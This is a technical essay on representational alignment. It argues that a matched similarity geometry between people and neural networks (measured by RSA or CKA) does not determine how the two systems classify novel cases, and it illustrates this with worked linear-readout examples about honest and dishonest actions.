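# Why Matched Similarity Geometry Leaves Concept Boundaries Open on Novel Cases

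## Background: representations, similarity judgments and concept boundaries

Representational alignment is the degree to which two information-processing systems, such as a person and a neural network, represent the world alike. In *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) review research on it in cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning. Researchers in all three fields often present the same items to both systems, measure how similar each pair of items is for each system, and score how well the two sets of similarities match.

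A high score indicates that the same things are alike for a network as for people. People may infer that the network also shares human concepts and will classify untested cases as people would. This inference matters most for concepts of value such as honesty or harm, because developers want a model to handle situations they never thought to check. Whether this is right depends on what the similarities determine, and working that out requires some definitions and a little linear algebra.

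### From items to a similarity matrix

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, or vector, from the one before, and a researcher can read off the vector at any layer. The vector of internal activity that a system assigns to an item x is the item's representation, written h(x). In an example from Ramidi and Scharp (2026), *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, a language model might store the word "cat" as [0.1, −0.4, 0.5, …], close to the vector for "kitten" and far from the one for "truck". Brain activity can also be described as a vector. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, treat each neuron in a region as one axis of a space, so that a pattern of activity across the neurons is a point in that space.

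Real representations often have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and a single coordinate seldom has an obvious meaning. The definitions need only an invented network that represents four everyday actions with two coordinates. For simplicity, we assume the first coordinate varies with honesty and the second separates actions involving wallets from those involving change.

| Action | h(x) | Return wallet | Hand back change | Keep wallet | Keep change |
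| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Return a wallet you found | (2, 1) | 5 | 3 | −3 | −5 |
| Hand back extra change from a cashier | (2, −1) | 3 | 5 | −5 | −3 |
| Keep a wallet you found | (−2, 1) | −3 | −5 | 5 | 3 |
| Keep extra change from a cashier | (−2, −1) | −5 | −3 | 3 | 5 |

Each number in the right-hand block is the inner product of two representations, calculated by multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and adding the products. For returning the wallet and keeping it, the inner product is 2 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = −3. The block is the similarity matrix K, or Gram matrix, of the four actions. If X is the matrix with one representation in each row, then K = XXᵀ.

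The same numbers give the distances, since the squared distance between x and y is K(x, x) + K(y, y) − 2K(x, y). The distance from returning the wallet is 2 to handing back the change, 4 to keeping the wallet, and √20 (about 4.47) to keeping the change. This pattern of distances or inner products is the similarity geometry of the items.

This example places honest and dishonest actions on opposite sides of the origin by construction. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) examined real activations in 23 models. For each moral category, it averaged the centred activations of the most typical actions, then computed the cosine similarity between the averages for opposing categories (the inner product after rescaling both vectors to length 1). For care and harm, the cosine averaged 0.31 and was positive in 18 of the 23 models, so in most models the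 two vectors pointed in somewhat similar directions.

### Collecting similarity from people

Researchers can't observe a person's h(x) directly, so they usually ask people about similarity. The simplest way is to have people rate pairs. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) did this with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office". Participants rated pairs from 0 (very dissimilar) to 100 (the same). Fifty actions make 1,225 pairs, assuming the order within a pair doesn't matter. The 200 participants gave 140 ratings each, and every pair received more than 20, which the researchers averaged.

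The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items, so rating them all quickly becomes a large task. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (Sanders, Dickson and colleagues, 2025) uses 360 photographs of rocks, which make 64,620 pairs. People rated the similarity of these pairs on a scale from 1 to 9, but most pairs received only one or two ratings.

An alternative is the odd-one-out task. A participant sees three items and picks the one least like the other two, so people can't differ in how they use a numerical scale. *From photos to sketches*, a study of how people and networks process photographs and drawings of objects, used these choices to build a table of similarities. The similarity of two objects was the share of trials containing both in which participants picked the third object as the odd one out.

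With many items, counting no longer works. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe a collection by Hebart and others from 2020 with 1.46 million choices over 1,854 kinds of object. That sounds like a lot, but 1,854 objects make over a billion possible triplets, so the choices cover less than 0.2 percent of them. A statistical model fills in the rest. It gives every object a vector v and sets the probability that people leave objects a and b together, out of a triplet a, b, c, at

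exp(v_a·v_b) / [exp(v_a·v_b) + exp(v_a·v_c) + exp(v_b·v_c)].

Fitting the vectors to the choices produced 49 interpretable dimensions. If people's vectors for the four actions were those in the table above, people comparing keeping the wallet with the two honest actions would pick it as the odd one out about 99.7 percent of the time. Vectors obtained this way are inferred from behaviour, which is much less direct than reading a network's activity.

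*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) also lists arrangement tasks, in which participants lay out many items at once and put similar ones close together.

### Scoring the match

For a network, researchers can compute the table from its representations or, if it is a language model, prompt it for ratings as they would a person. Wynn and colleagues did both, using vectors from 16 embedding models and ratings from four OpenAI models. The two methods may disagree because a prompted rating is an output of the model rather than a measure of the geometry of its internal activity.

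Odd-one-out data allow a direct comparison between networks and people. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* describes the usual procedure, which finds the pair in each triplet with the largest inner product and counts the remaining item as the network's choice. The score is the fraction of triplets on which that choice matches the human one, and guessing would score one third. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* used the same rule to simulate 20 million choices from the next-to-last layer of a vision network.

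Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares whole tables. Kriegeskorte and Kievit give it as three steps: estimate the activity pattern for each item, compute the dissimilarity d of every pair, and correlate the dissimilarities of the two systems. For systems A and B,

RSA(A, B) = corr( d_A(i, j), d_B(i, j) ), taken over all pairs i < j.

The correlation includes each pair once and leaves out the zeros on the diagonal. It is often Spearman's, which first replaces each number with its rank. Suppose people rate the similarity of the two honest actions at 80, and that of the two dishonest actions at 80 too. They rate the pair of wallet actions and the pair of change actions at 30 each, and the remaining pairs at 10. The order of the pairs is then the same as in the invented network, so Spearman's correlation is 1. Pearson's correlation, which uses the numbers themselves, is 0.995 if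 dissimilarity is 100 minus the rating.

An RSA score of 1 with Spearman's correlation means that both systems rank all the pairs in the same order, from most to least alike. With Pearson's, it means the stricter condition that one set of dissimilarities is an increasing linear function of the other. Wynn and colleagues preferred Spearman's because two raters may use a scale differently. Sanders and colleagues found such a difference with GPT-4o, whose ratings under their baseline prompt were bunched toward the low end compared with people's. Actual scores can be far below 1. On Wynn and colleagues' 50 actions, the best match to the human table was GPT-4's, at 0.396.

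The other standard score is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing neural networks. It works on inner products. Let K and L be the similarity matrices of two systems for the same n items. Inner products depend on where the origin lies, so the method first shifts each system's representations until their mean is zero. In matrix form this replaces K by HKH, where H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ, I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of n ones. Then

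CKA(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / √[ tr(KHKH) · tr(LHLH) ].

The numerator multiplies the two centred matrices cell by cell and adds up the products. The denominator divides out their overall size. For linear CKA, the version with plain inner products, the same score in terms of centred representations X and Y is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ ),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, explains the score as the cosine of the angle between the two centred matrices. It runs from 0 to 1.

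A second invented network has the same two coordinates but with the emphasis swapped, so returning the wallet is (1, 2), handing back the change is (1, −2), and so on. Honesty now has less weight than the object involved. Linear CKA between the two networks is 128/272, about 0.47, and RSA with Spearman's correlation gives 0.5.

A linear CKA of 1 between two systems means that one system's centred similarity matrix is a positive multiple of the other's. The distances among the sampled items (the items on which researchers compared the systems) are then the same in both systems, up to one common factor. The two clouds of points therefore have the same shape, though they may differ in position, orientation and size.

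### Readouts and boundaries

None of this yet classifies anything. To get from a representation to a verdict such as "honest", a system needs a rule, and the simplest useful one is a linear readout:

f(x) = w·h(x) + b.

The rule multiplies each coordinate of the representation x by a weight from w, adds the results, and adds a constant b to get a score f(x). The concept applies where f(x) is positive. The concept boundary is the set of points where f(x) = 0, which is a line in a two-dimensional space and a flat surface in a higher-dimensional one. Changing the direction of w rotates the boundary, and changing b shifts it. In the network shown in the table, w = (1, 0) and b = 0 give the four actions scores of 2, 2, −2 and −2, so the rule reads out honesty perfectly, and its boundary runs along the second axis.

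It matters whether the readout is the network's own or a researcher's. A researcher can take a network's representations, label some of the items, and choose w and b to match the labels. A common method, ridge regression, minimises the squared difference between scores and labels plus a penalty on the squared size of the weights. The network only supplies the vectors.

But the network also has its own weights, learned in training. Kornblith and colleagues write a standard next layer as σ(XW + β), where σ is a fixed function applied to each number. Each column of W, with its entry in β, is a linear readout that the network itself uses. Suppose the next layer of the invented network contained only the readout w = (0, 1), which separates wallets from change. The researcher's honesty readout would still be right on all four actions, but honesty would not affect anything the network did afterwards.

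Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, state the premise behind fitted readouts, which is that whatever a linear readout can recover from one layer is readily accessible to the layers just after it, though those layers may not use it. They also derive linear CKA from fitted readouts. They assign a random target value to each sampled item, fit a readout with a penalty on its weights in each system, and take the inner product of the two sets of outputs. The average of this inner product over many uncorrelated targets, suitably normalised, is linear CKA. When linear CKA is 1, readouts fitted this way give the same outputs in both systems, up to scale, on the sampled items.

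Wynn and colleagues used both kinds of readout. In their main experiments, they froze a model's similarity matrix and trained a separate learner on top of it with human scores, so the experimenters supplied the readout. In a side experiment, they gave nine language models a list of earlier rewards and prompted them to choose among ten numbered actions. Here the models' own later layers produced the choice.

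### Geometry, labels and boundary

The geometry of a set of items, their labels, and the boundary that extends those labels to new items can each vary while the other two stay fixed, though the three are easy to confuse.

The geometry does not determine the labels. There are 16 ways to mark the four actions yes or no, and a linear readout can produce 14 of them from the same table, including "honest", "about a wallet" and "only returning the wallet". (The two it cannot produce group opposite corners together, for instance returning the wallet with keeping the change.) Different geometries can also support the same labels. Kriegeskorte and Kievit draw ten hypothetical arrangements of items, and two classes can be told apart in eight of them, though not always with a straight boundary. In a similar result from data, *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and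 Large Language Models* (2026) found fairly strong agreement between models and people when it compared their judgments directly, and substantially weaker agreement under RSA.

Geometry and labels together can still leave the boundary undetermined. For the same table and honesty labels, consider the readouts w = (1, 0) and w = (1, 0.5), both with b = 0. The second scores the four actions 2.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −2.5, so it gives them the same labels as the first. A novel case is an item outside the sample, such as keeping a coin found on the pavement. If the network places this case at (0.5, −2), the first readout scores it 0.5 and the second −0.5, so only the first groups it with the honest actions.

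In Wynn and colleagues' study, 200 participants gave the similarity ratings, and another 200 supplied the labels by rating the actions on ten values. One of these was morality, rated from 0 for a very bad action to 100 for a very good one, and the researchers counted anything under 50 as bad. The learner received feedback on 25 of the 50 actions and then had to choose among the other 25. Its choices depended on the similarities, the scores of the first 25 actions, and the fitting method that extended those scores to the rest.

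## The inference from matched similarity to shared concepts, and the argument against it

Wynn and colleagues motivate their experiment with a robot assistant that learns its owner's values from feedback. If the robot steals candy and the owner penalises it, the robot should also avoid other actions that the owner considers similar and harmful, without trying each one first. A measure of similarity that matches the owner's plausibly helps, because a penalty for one action then extends to the actions the owner considers similar.

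For a person and a model in general, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The person and the model agree on the similarities of the sampled items.
2. They agree on the labels of those items.
3. Similarity governs how labels extend to further items.
4. So the person and the model will agree on novel cases.

Researchers can check premises 1 and 2 on the sample. Premise 3, a claim about how both systems work, is much harder to check. Wynn and colleagues build it into their theoretical analysis through their choice of learner. A teacher scores some actions, and a student predicts scores for new ones by Gaussian process regression, which uses only similarities and the scores of earlier actions. The student's error is the gap between its predictions and those it would make with the teacher's similarities. In the simplified cases they solve, this error grows steadily as the student's similarities depart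 from the teacher's.

A person or a language model need not learn that way. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested something close to premise 3 inside language models. They trained models to follow one value at a time and measured how this changed the models' adherence to other values. The similarity of two values' internal representations predicted the spread with a rank correlation of 0.45, where the ceiling for a symmetric measure was about 0.89. Similarity between written descriptions of the values managed only 0.05. So similarity does seem to be related to how training spreads, but only in part, and it matters a lot which similarity one measures. (The study compared values within models, and didn't compare models with people.)

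### Who relies on the inference

A prominent recent example is AligNet, which researchers at Google DeepMind and several academic institutions present in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. They first fitted an adapter to a pretrained vision model so that it approximated human odd-one-out choices about 1,854 objects. They then used the adapted model as a "teacher" to generate similarity judgments for about a million other images, and fine-tuned further models to reproduce them. The method depends on a version of the inference, since the teacher has to supply human-like similarity judgments for images that nobody has judged.

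The researchers credit the new geometry with better generalisation when a model gets a single labelled example of each class and when the test images come from different subpopulations than the training images. In *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, Lampinen and Greff (2025) told a general audience that closer alignment with people improves vision models across the board. This causal claim has decent support because the team compared the same models before and after fine-tuning. But for these tests they fitted new linear readouts to labelled images, so an improvement means that the new geometry makes the tested categories easier to learn, which is a weaker claim than conclusion 4. The researchers are also wary of aligning models too closely with people, because human judgments contain flaws and contradictions that a technical system may be better off without.

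Other papers cite the link to generalisation as a reason for measuring similarity. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, compared 77 models with people on 128 everyday concepts. They justify the comparison by citing earlier work in which better-aligned models learned from fewer examples, performed better on unfamiliar data and made more human-like errors. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* also lists better generalisation among the reasons researchers align models with people.

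Some of the evidence is only correlational. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization* (2026) reports that vision models whose representations are closer to human brain activity also tend to generalise better, but better training data could produce both. Alignment also does not improve performance on every task. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026), training models that handle both images and text to match human similarity judgments slightly lowered their scores on general benchmarks.

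For values, *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* states the causal claim in its title. Wynn and colleagues more cautiously call representational alignment "helpful (although not sufficient)" for value alignment, but still conclude that it affects how well an AI system can learn human values and so act in line with them.

Most of these claims are that models with more human-like similarities do better than models with less human-like ones, whereas conclusion 4 is about agreement itself. A developer who wants to rely on a similarity match instead of testing needs something close to conclusion 4, because a model can do better than its competitors and still get many important cases wrong.

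### Where agreement can fail

The counterargument is that a person and a model can satisfy the first two premises, as far as anyone can measure, and still disagree about a novel case. Those premises leave room for disagreement in four places.

The score may not establish an exact match. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025), researchers fitted a linear transformation of each vision model's representations to human odd-one-out choices, and models with quite different geometries became much more alike. A good match after fitting may therefore come partly from the fitting itself.

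An exact match on the sample does not show that the two systems would place a new item in the same way. A person's and a network's similarities could match exactly for the four actions with wallets and change, but the network might place keeping a coin found on the pavement nearest to handing back change, while the person places it nearest to keeping change.

Even if both systems represent the coin at the same point, they may label it differently. In the earlier example, the readouts (1, 0) and (1, 0.5) give the same labels to all four actions but different labels to the coin.

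The last difficulty is that people's categories may not follow their own similarity judgments. Taking a wallet out of a stranger's bag closely resembles taking your own wallet back out of a thief's bag, but most people would call only the first stealing.

Better measurement could, in principle, deal with an inexact match. It could also reduce the problem of where new items land, if researchers measured the similarities between each new item and the sampled ones. In both Wynn and colleagues' analysis and their experiments, errors in these cross-similarities did more damage than errors in the similarities among the items the learner had already tried. But cross-similarities are available only for cases that somebody has thought to measure. And similarity data alone cannot show that people or models use similarity to extend their labels, which premise 3 requires.

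### Possible, equally supported or likely

"The model might draw the boundary elsewhere" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest reading is that a divergent boundary is possible, and the two readouts that disagree about the coin are enough to establish this. *The Geometry of Updates* (Sweeney, 2026) proves a related result for a model's final readout layer. For any score that depends only on representations, there are two tasks that the score can't tell apart because the representations of their test items are identical, yet training on one task changes the readout in a direction at right angles to the change from training on the other. The proof uses two tasks with separate sets of labels. Sweeney states that this is a clean example, not a description of typical tasks, and that CKA can still be informative under favourable conditions.

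A stronger claim is that the evidence supports the divergent boundary as well as it supports the human one. This requires showing that both boundaries fit the sample and that there is no other good reason to prefer one of them. The coin example doesn't show the second. Suppose a readout has to give each of the four actions a score of at least 1 in the right direction. Along (1, 0), this takes weights with a squared length of 0.25, while along (1, 0.5) it takes about 0.56. If a preference for small weights is justified, it is a reason to favour the first readout, even though both classify the sample correctly. How to justify that preference is a harder question, closely related to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's riddle about why some predicates extend to new cases and others don't.

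The most important claim in practice is that trained networks are likely to diverge from people. No constructed example can establish this, because it depends on which boundaries training produces. Testing it requires training many networks, keeping those that match people on a sample, and counting how often they disagree with people on cases held back from the comparison. The result will depend on how researchers choose those cases, because a network could agree with people about nearly every new photograph of a dog and still be unreliable about new kinds of deception.

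These claims are easy to confuse. A proof that divergence is possible does not show that trained networks will probably diverge. And even if networks usually agree with people on new items, it does not follow that the similarity match guarantees agreement.

### The objection that this proves too much

One response to the counterargument is that it applies to all induction. Any finite set of observations fits endlessly many rules that make different predictions about the next one. Two people who have agreed about every case of honesty they ever discussed could disagree about the next, and neither can inspect the other's concept to find its boundary. Yet they rely on each other's concepts every day, mostly successfully.

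Testing the novel cases directly does not solve the problem either. Once researchers test a case, it becomes part of the sample, and infinitely many boundaries still fit the larger sample. If underdetermination were enough to defeat the inference from similarity, it would also defeat the inference from test results, which a critic would presumably recommend instead.

The objection can go further, because some possible boundaries are more probable than others. Learners favour simple rules, and most logically possible alternatives are ones no sensible training process would find. There is also evidence that similarities carry over to new items. Ramidi and Scharp describe work by Aho and colleagues in which an agent had to match two new words with two new images, using only the words' similarities to words it already knew and the images' similarities to the corresponding known images. With about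 21 known concepts, the agent was right about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

All this is correct, so the mere possibility of a divergent boundary doesn't make the match worthless. But it doesn't show that the match is worth much. Two people who agree about honesty usually share a language, a species and years of being corrected by others, which give them grounds to expect agreement before anyone measures similarity. For a person and a model, the relevant question is how much the match adds to whatever else constrains them both, such as shared data, similar architecture or a preference for simple solutions.

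Probabilities make this more precise. Let A be agreement on some novel case, M the observed match, and C everything else known to constrain the two systems. Bayes' theorem gives

P(A | M, C) / P(not A | M, C) = [P(A | C) / P(not A | C)] × [P(M | A, C) / P(M | not A, C)].

The last ratio measures what the match contributes. Suppose the other constraints already make agreement 70 percent likely, and a match turns up in 90 percent of the pairs of systems that go on to agree. If a match also turns up in 80 percent of the pairs that go on to disagree, observing one raises the probability of agreement only to about 72 percent. If it turns up in just 20 percent of them, the probability rises to about 91 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why interpreting a high similarity score requires knowing how often systems that later disagree score as high.

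Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity, which are simple enough to analyse exactly. They characterise every setting of the weights that minimises the error on the training data. If that is the only constraint, the similarities in the hidden layer can be almost anything. For example, they show one solution that arranges the training items in the shape of an elephant. But if the network must also have the smallest possible sum of squared weights, the training data completely determine both the similarity matrix and the output for every possible input.

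So two such networks with the same training data and the smallest weights will match in their similarities and agree on every novel case. The agreement comes from these shared constraints rather than from the match. Anyone who knew about the data and the weights could have predicted the agreement without observing the match. Someone who knew only that both networks fit the data would learn more from a match, because it would be unlikely if the hidden layers could have been arranged in almost any way. For that observer, the match is evidence that the networks share further constraints.

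This is probably the most favourable reading of the inference for people and language models too, but the constraints are much less clear in their case. Ramidi and Scharp discuss three possible explanations for similar geometries across systems: the algorithms that produce the representations, the way human brains process information, and the human environments on Earth that all the data come from. Each gives different grounds for expecting agreement. If the cause is a common environment, for example, we have good reason to expect agreement about further cases from that environment and less reason to expect it elsewhere.

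This is a problem because developers would most like to rely on a match in situations that nobody thought to check. For ordinary cases of honesty, which people have written about at length, shared data already make agreement likely. In unchecked situations, which may look little like the training data, the other constraints are weaker and the match would have to contribute more.

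## What an exact match fixes in a linear readout

If two systems have exactly the same similarity matrix K for the sampled items, their representations of those items can differ only by a rotation or a reflection. Several standard methods for fitting a linear readout are unaffected by rotations and reflections, so with the same labels they produce the same scores on the sample in both systems. But the score of a novel case also depends on its similarity to each sampled item, which K doesn't include.

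### Equal inner products leave only a rotation

Let X and Y be matrices holding two systems' representations of the same n items, with one item per row. If one system has fewer coordinates, we can add columns of zeros to its matrix without changing any inner product. Suppose XXᵀ = YYᵀ = K. Then Y = XQ for some matrix Q with QQᵀ = I, which is a rotation or a reflection.

Any weighted sum of the first system's representations, c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ, has squared length cᵀKc. The same weighted sum of the second system's representations has the same squared length, so the map that sends the first sum to the second preserves lengths. The map is consistent because if two sets of weights give the same point in the first system, the difference between the two sums has length zero there, and therefore in the second system too. A linear map that preserves every length is a rotation or a reflection. If the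 sampled items don't span the space, Q can match the first system's unused directions to the second's in any way that preserves lengths and angles.

Harvey and colleagues reach the same conclusion using the Procrustes distance, which is the distance left between two sets of points after the best rotation or reflection of one onto the other. It equals a distance between the two similarity matrices, so if the matrices are equal, the Procrustes distance is zero.

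Similarity data from people are usually closer to distances than to inner products. Distances are enough to recover the inner products once the origin is at the mean of the items. If d(i, j) is the distance between items i and j, their centred inner product is

−½ [ d(i, j)² − rᵢ − rⱼ + m ],

where rᵢ is the average squared distance from item i to all n items (including itself) and m is the average of the whole table. In the four-action example, the squared distances from returning the wallet are 0, 4, 16 and 20. Their average is 10, as it is for every other action, so the formula gives 5, 3, −3 and −5. This is the first row of K, because that network's representations already had a mean of zero.

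Two systems with equal distances can differ by a shift as well as a rotation. A readout's constant b absorbs the shift, as long as the fitting method doesn't penalise b. A linear CKA of 1 also allows a common scale factor, which changes the effect of any penalty on the weights unless the researcher rescales the penalty. An RSA score of 1 with Spearman's correlation fixes only the order of the dissimilarities, so the theorem doesn't apply.

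### Fitting methods that ignore rotation

If w is a readout without a constant term for the first system, then v = Qᵀw is a readout for the second. Its scores on the sample are Yv = XQQᵀw = Xw, the same as those of w, and v has the same length as w. Every readout in one system therefore has a counterpart in the other with the same length and the same scores on the sample.

This matters because common fitting methods look only at those two things:

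- Ridge regression minimises ‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖², where y lists the labels and λ sets the strength of the penalty.
- Minimum-norm fitting finds the shortest w that reproduces the labels exactly, so that Xw = y.
- Maximum-margin classification finds the shortest w that gives every item a score of at least 1 in the direction of its label.

If w is the best readout for the first system, its counterpart must be the best for the second, and the two readouts give the same scores on the sample. This also holds if each readout includes an unpenalised constant.

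Some methods depend on the coordinates. One example is fitting the labels with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which tends to use few coordinates. Given one item at (2, 1) with label 1, this method gives w = (0.5, 0) and scores a novel case at (0, 1) as 0. If we rotate both points so that the first lies on an axis, the method scores the novel case 0.2. The minimum-Euclidean-norm readout scores it 0.2 before and after the rotation.

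Gradient descent, the usual way to train networks, is also unaffected by rotation if the representations stay fixed and the readout's weights start at zero. Each step then adds a combination of sampled representations to the weights, so the weights remain a combination of those representations. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, summarise earlier work in which gradient descent of this kind finds minimum-norm weights. They add that very wide networks, or networks with large initial weights, behave approximately as if their representations were fixed. Other networks change their representations substantially as they learn, so comparing the finished representations doesn't determine what the network's own readout learned during training.

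### The score of a novel case

The formula for a new score follows from ridge regression in a few steps, again without the constant. Split w into a part built from the sampled representations and a part at right angles to all of them. The second part contributes nothing to any score on the sample but makes w longer, so the best w doesn't have one. That means w = Xᵀa, a weighted sum of the sampled representations with some weights a. The scores on the sample become Ka and the squared length of w becomes aᵀKa, so the task is to minimise

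‖y − Ka‖² + λaᵀKa.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution a = (K + λI)⁻¹y. The score of a novel case is the inner product of w with its representation, so each weight in a multiplies the novel case's similarity to one sampled item. If K* is the column of these cross-similarities,

f(x*) = K*ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y.

Setting λ = 0 gives the minimum-norm readout, using the pseudo-inverse of K if K has no inverse. K and the labels determine everything to the right of K*ᵀ, but a match on the sample doesn't determine K*.

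Suppose two labeled items have representations of length 1 at right angles, so K = I. Their labels are +1 and −1, and λ = 0. Then a = (1, −1), and the score of a novel case is its similarity to the first item minus its similarity to the second. In one system these similarities are (0.6, 0.2), so the score is +0.4. In another they are (0.2, 0.6), so the score is −0.4. The two systems classify the case oppositely even though they have the same K, labels and fitting rule. A stronger penalty doesn't remove the disagreement, because it divides both scores by 1 + λ, which doesn't change their signs.

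Two networks that represent the four actions identically can also classify keeping the coin found on the pavement differently. With honesty labels for the four actions and λ = 0, the formula gives w = (0.5, 0) for both networks. If the first network places keeping the coin at (0.5, −2), its cross-similarities are −1, 3, −3 and 1, and its score is 0.25. If the second places it at (−0.5, −2), the cross-similarities are −3, 1, −1 and 3, and the score is −0.25, so only the first network groups keeping the coin with the honest actions.

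A researcher who noticed the problem and added the coin to the comparison might not be alarmed, because linear CKA between these two networks is about 0.96 over all five items. One displaced item has little effect on a score that averages over the whole table, and the effect usually shrinks as the sample grows.

If two systems have the same K, K*, labels and fitting rule, they give the novel case the same score, because nothing else enters the calculation. It doesn't matter what the coordinates mean or how many there are. Someone who can measure K* for a case can therefore predict agreement on it without labeling it, if both systems extend labels by that rule.

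An approximate match of K* can be enough. If K is the same and no cross-similarity differs by more than δ, the two scores differ by at most δ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights in a. For the four actions that sum is 0.25, so the coin's score of 0.25 keeps its sign as long as each cross-similarity changes by less than 1. In the second network each changes by exactly 2. Cases with scores near zero, where the location of the boundary matters most, have much less room for error.

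### Agreement averaged over tasks

Measured matches are seldom exact, but a linear CKA below 1 still measures the average agreement between the readouts that Harvey and colleagues fit to random targets in each system. Each list z of targets, one for every compared item, is a possible task.

Penalising the size of the readout's weights gives linear CKA. Penalising the size of its outputs instead gives the average squared correlation from canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which pairs directions in one system with directions in the other so that their outputs correlate as strongly as possible. CKA therefore gives more weight to directions along which the items vary a lot, while CCA weights directions equally regardless of how much the items vary along them.

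An average over tasks can be misleading about any one of them. The two invented networks from the background section, in which honesty and the object involved swap emphasis, have a linear CKA of only 0.47, but their fitted honesty readouts give the same outputs up to scale. The opposite case, in which similarity is high but the networks differ on honesty, is more worrying. Suppose the honesty coordinate of the four actions is ±1 in one network and 0 in another, while the object coordinate is ±5 in both. Linear CKA is above 0.999, but the second network represents returning a wallet and keeping it as the same point, so no readout of that network can separate them.

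Harvey and colleagues also give formulas for the extreme cases. If A and B are the two systems' similarity matrices, adjusted for the penalty, the best and worst agreement over tasks of unit length are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of ½(AB + BA). (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that it keeps on the same line.) Even when the systems match exactly, the smallest eigenvalue is zero, because neither centred system produces any output for a task that gives every item the same target. Zero can therefore mean that neither system can express the task. A negative eigenvalue is evidence of conflict, because it means that for some task the two sets of fitted outputs point in partly opposite directions.

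Their last result relates differences in shape to differences in readouts. Let E be the average squared difference between the two systems' outputs over random tasks, and let P be the Procrustes distance between their representations after an adjustment for the penalty. Let R be the effective number of directions over which the difference between A and B is spread. If each matrix has diagonal entries that sum to 1,

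P⁴ / R ≤ E ≤ (4P² − P⁴) / R.

A Procrustes distance of zero makes E zero too, so systems with the same shape have the same readouts on average. The reverse is less reliable, because readouts can be close on average even when the shapes are far apart. If E is 0.1, P² lies between about 0.05 and 0.45 when R is 2, but between about 0.59 and 1.41 when R is 20, where the largest possible value is 2.

These results all concern the items in the comparison. The tasks z vary, but each assigns targets to the same items, and the outputs are compared on those items. Harvey and colleagues sketch an extension in which the items are drawn at random from a distribution of inputs and the sample grows without limit. The score then estimates average agreement over the whole distribution. This covers unmeasured items of the same sort, at least on average, but not inputs that the distribution rarely or never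 produces.

### Similarity of information and similarity of verdicts

Almudévar and Ortega (2026) argue in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity for every task whose answer is a function of the input. This seems to conflict with the two-item example. "Is this action honest?" looks like such a task, so the guarantee appears to cover it.

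By their definitions, two representations are representationally similar if each contains all the information about the input that the other contains, and functionally similar for a task if each contains all the information about the correct answer that the other contains. "Similar" here means exactly equivalent, so a high similarity score isn't enough. Representational similarity guarantees functional similarity when the input determines the correct answer, because a representation that contains everything another does about the input also contains everything the other does about that answer.

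But two systems whose representations contain equal information can still give different verdicts. Almudévar and Ortega acknowledge this, saying that the predictions coincide if each system has a perfect readout, one that extracts everything the representation contains about the answer. A readout trained on a few labels may not be perfect.

The two-item example satisfies their condition. The first system can represent the two sampled items and the novel case as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.2), and the second as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.2, 0.6). Each system keeps the three items distinct, so both contain the same information about which item they received. A linear map plus a constant even converts one set of points exactly into the other. The guarantee therefore holds, but the two minimum-norm readouts still give different answers for the novel case.

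Almudévar and Ortega also prove a version for limited readouts. If an allowed map converts the first system's representations into the second's, the second system's readout will work on the converted representations. This is useful for transferring an existing readout, but a person and a model learn their readouts separately from the same few labels, and the result doesn't cover that case.

The guarantee also depends on a distribution of inputs, because the measures of information are averages over that distribution and an input with probability zero contributes nothing. Two representations could be equivalent for every photograph in a collection and differ arbitrarily on drawings. If the distribution includes all the cases a developer cares about, the guarantee covers them, but the developer would need to know how both systems represent those cases to establish that the representations are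 equivalent.

Their experiments support the claim within these limits. They compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 vision models trained on standard image datasets. For each pair, they trained a converter, called a stitcher, that passes one network's representations to the later layers of another. They then divided the accuracy of the combined network by that of the network that supplied the later layers. As representational similarity approached 1, the probability that this ratio exceeded 0.95 also approached 1. They report no tests on inputs from a different distribution, and they compared networks only with others of the same broad type.

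Accuracy is also a coarse measure of agreement. Two networks that each classify 90 percent of images correctly can disagree on as many as 20 percent. The link is looser still for CKA and RSA. Both correlated strongly with the new measure of representational similarity in fully connected networks (R² of 0.937 and 0.912), but Almudévar and Ortega describe them as empirical proxies. A high CKA doesn't establish the exact equivalence that Almudévar and Ortega's proof assumes.

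### What helps a readout transfer

Readouts often extend successfully to new items, partly for geometric reasons. The simplest is margin, the distance between the sampled items and the boundary. A representation's distance from the boundary is the absolute value of its score divided by the length of w. If a new item is closer to a sampled item than that sampled item is to the boundary, both must receive the same label.

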